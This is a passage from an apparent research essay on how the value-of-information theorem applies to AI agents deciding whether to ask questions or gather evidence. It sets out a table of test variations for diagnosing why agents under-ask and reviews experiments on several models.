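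The theorem assigns no value to transforming evidence, because its ideal agent has already drawn every conclusion from that evidence. For a real agent, transformation can matter a great deal, as with the digits of the safe's combination. Li and colleagues gave models grade-school math problems in words and as equations, and the models were generally better at identifying the missing fact from the equations. An agent that fails on the version in words may need to rewrite the problem before asking a question.

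Liu and colleagues point out that a value-of-information rule can rank only the actions an agent has. An agent whose software offers only search can't choose to reorganize its evidence, however well it estimates values. They propose testing separately whether an agent recognizes that its evidence is inadequate, selects a suitable action, and uses the result. In one version of the test, researchers would tell the agent which action it needs. In another, they would make the same action available without saying when to use it. An agent that succeeds only when told can use evidence but doesn't notice when it needs some.

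### What a failure shows

An agent that doesn't ask for a fact it needs may be estimating the value of the answer badly. It may have a habit, acquired in training, of answering at once. Or it may have no stable preferences, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it, because there is no expected utility for it to maximize. These explanations predict different results if an experimenter changes the test:

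| Change to the test | Poor estimates of value | Habit of answering at once | No stable preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent what each answer could be worth | Asks the right questions | Still asks too few | Depends on the wording |
| Make it ask several questions before it acts | Often asks about the wrong facts | Asks well, and does better | No consistent pattern |
| Raise the stakes | Asks more, perhaps about the wrong facts | Asks as few as before | May ask more or fewer |
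| Reword the task without changing the facts | Asks much the same questions | Asks as few as before | Asks different questions |

Raising the stakes also helps to show whether an agent asks few questions out of habit or because it dislikes bothering people. An agent that weighs this dislike against the value of an answer would still satisfy the theorem, and it would ask more when more was at stake.

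Existing experiments make some of these changes, though on different models and tasks. The large gains from forced questions in *InteractComp* fit a habit of answering at once. So does the behavior of GLM-5.3 Flash in Ask2Decide, where it averaged less than one question per task on all but the two largest tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 3.3 questions on easy tasks and 11.2 on the larger ones, but many were about facts that turned out not to matter, so poor estimates of value seem a more likely explanation for its behavior. The model that always checked the file format had the opposite habit of seeking information.

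The behavior of Zhang and colleagues' search agents is harder to explain. The researchers asked their models to estimate the chance of success if they answered now and if they continued. At 595 points, Llama 3.1 8B's estimates favored answering, yet it answered at only 32 of them. Better estimates wouldn't help an agent that doesn't act on the ones it has. The smaller models also didn't use the number of useless results they had seen in a row to decide when to stop, even when they were told that number.

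That result alone doesn't prove that the model has no stable preferences. The probabilities it states may not be the ones that guide its choices, and some other set of probabilities and utilities might fit what it does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) therefore separates whether an agent acts on its stated beliefs from whether those beliefs obey the laws of probability. To settle the matter for a search agent, an experimenter could ignore its stated beliefs, vary the price, the stakes and the wording, and check whether any single set of utilities and probabilities fits all its choices.
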